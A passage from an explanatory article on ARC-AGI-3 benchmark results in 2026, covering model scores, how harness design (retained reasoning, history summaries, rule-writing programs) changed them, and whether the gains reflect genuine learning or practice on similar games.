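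The organisers also revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people could complete. This ensures that people can complete the games without training, but it gives them an advantage in the comparison with AI systems, because the organisers did not remove games that AI systems could not complete.

### From near zero to 100 per cent

At launch the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by two newer models, both of which scored below 0.5 per cent. In one common failure, a model saw what a move did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Models also abandoned correct ideas or held on to wrong ones.

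In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. In September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

The set-ups used different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history of a long game.

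| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | about 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

Faisal gives the December scores. The estimate for Sol comes from a note by OpenAI that intenex, a contributor to an online forum, quotes.

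With the harness that keeps its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. They had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they could complete a game.

Scores were lower in the separate contest for open-source systems, which have to run offline. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56 per cent, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

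### Memory and strategy in the harness

OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company said the harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew beyond 175,000 characters.

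OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

People playing the games can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so letting a model keep its earlier reasoning arguably makes the comparison fairer. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it is the same for all models, and because the organisers think an AI with human-level general ability should be able to manage by writing good notes. The Decoder reports that Chollet nevertheless accepted OpenAI's settings because any customer can use them and they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3.

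The harness made a large difference to both models' scores, but so did the change of model, so the headline of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. The article is right that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. But if OpenAI's estimate for Sol is about right, Astra, the newer model, scored roughly 55 points higher than Sol on the standard harness and 70 points higher on the other.

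Extra reasoning on each move mattered little when the harness kept Astra's reasoning from earlier moves. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on that harness. On the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on the effort setting.

Some harnesses provide much more than memory. Researchers at Duke University built one that lets a model write programs to search its past moves. They worked with three of the public games, and the organisers then tried the harness on the others. On a variant of the game TR87, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0 per cent with and without the harness.

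The result on TR87 shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and make sensible moves when it had the right support. The organisers took the failure on BP35 as evidence that specially designed harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. The difficulty of BP35 may not explain that failure. It is one of the hardest public games for people to finish, but at least ten of the 14 people who tried it completed six or more of its nine levels, so it is not especially hard to start. Two games are too few to show how often such a harness would help.

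A later harness worked much more widely. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Two existing Claude models working together scored 99 per cent on the public games, and versions of GPT-5.6 scored 95 per cent.

The models still had to discover the rules of each game, but the researchers had told them how to do it. In an ability test for people, such instructions would count as coaching. For each model pair, Zeng and colleagues also had a stronger model or setting replay any game with a score below 80, and they kept the better result. They used only public games, so their scores don't measure how well the method would work on the harder private ones.

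### Fast learning or practice on similar games

Astra's high scores could mean that it learns new rules efficiently, or that OpenAI had trained it on many similar games. Outsiders can't rule out such training. The format has been public since the organisers released a preview in July 2025, and games are convenient training material because a program can check whether the player has won.

The record of Astra's play shows that it was learning something. While playing, it wrote compact notes on where the objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a third harness, where it could also write programs, it played a maze game with guards. It first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added rules for fighting and a model of how the patrols moved. The fighting rules and patrol movements were specific to the game, so Astra must have worked them out by playing, unless it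 had already seen the game. The maze was one of the public games, so it is less convincing evidence than a private game would be.

Practice could still explain why Astra was so good at taking such notes. S.F., the student who learned to repeat 79 digits, had to store a new list every time, but he did it with a code he had developed over hundreds of hours. Astra may similarly have learned a routine for unfamiliar grid games from thousands of other games. It would still be learning the rules of each new game, but with a method that might work poorly on anything else.

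Results on other tests are mixed. Astra scored 61 on a general index of AI performance compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, the same score as the model it replaced, according to TNW. A large gain in general learning ability should probably have raised that score, unless the tests in the index depend mainly on what a model already knows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A broad improvement could explain that result, but so could the heavy training in mathematics that developers give their models.

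The history of the series gives some reason to suspect that high scores come from practice. By March 2026, AI systems had effectively saturated the first two versions, as The Decoder noted at the time, yet no leading model scored above 0.5 per cent on the third. Skill with grid puzzles apparently did not carry over to games. The standard harness may account for part of this, because it discards a model's reasoning after every move, which does much more harm in a long game than in a puzzle with a single answer.

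Together, these results make it likely that the best models can now learn the rules of a short, unfamiliar game about as quickly as people can. How far this ability extends beyond grid games is much less certain. Testing the same models on a new kind of game before anyone could train for it would help settle the question.

### Experience that the score does not count

*ARC-AGI-3* presents the number of actions as a measure of learning efficiency, but it counts only actions in the game itself. A system that had never met a similar game and one that had practised on ten million of them would both score 100 per cent if they completed every level with the same number of actions as the human baseline.

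Chollet's own definition would separate them, because it would count whatever the second system learned from the ten million games as either experience or prior knowledge.

People also bring prior experience to these puzzles. They have handled objects since infancy, and many have played video games. The designers tried to avoid resemblances to existing games, which should reduce this advantage but cannot remove it.

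The score also doesn't measure what happens between moves. A model can reason for as long as it likes, or try out thousands of moves in a program of its own, without using an action. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game if it played each of the 55 games once. The organisers paid human players about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

Other researchers have tried to limit the training itself. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small model trained from scratch for an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles. It scored 44 per cent on the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but only 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that ARC-AGI-1 remains unsolved if the aim is to learn from little data. His model scores far below today's leading systems, but its score is a better measure of skill-acquisition efficiency in Chollet's sense, because readers know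 almost everything the model learned from. Vakde also notes that the training puzzles contain every concept the test puzzles need, so even this model did not face entirely new ones.

### Whether a perfect score means AGI

The organisers had said in advance that a top score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was AGI, which they define as AI that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. After Astra's test, ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and a sign of "meaningful progress towards generalization", but declined to call it AGI. Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence for that. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, while much of what people learn has none of these.

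Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and prominent critic of AI hype, was more positive than usual about Astra. In a post quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote that according to several reports it was "a genuine advance". He felt vindicated by its explicit models of how the games worked, since he had argued for years that AI needed something similar. But when Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced on 6 September that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

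The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require new ideas rather than applying known ones. The first scores will be the most informative, because developers will have had little chance to train models for the test. If the models that lead on ARC-AGI-3 also do well on the new tasks straight away, it will be harder to attribute their success to training on grid games.
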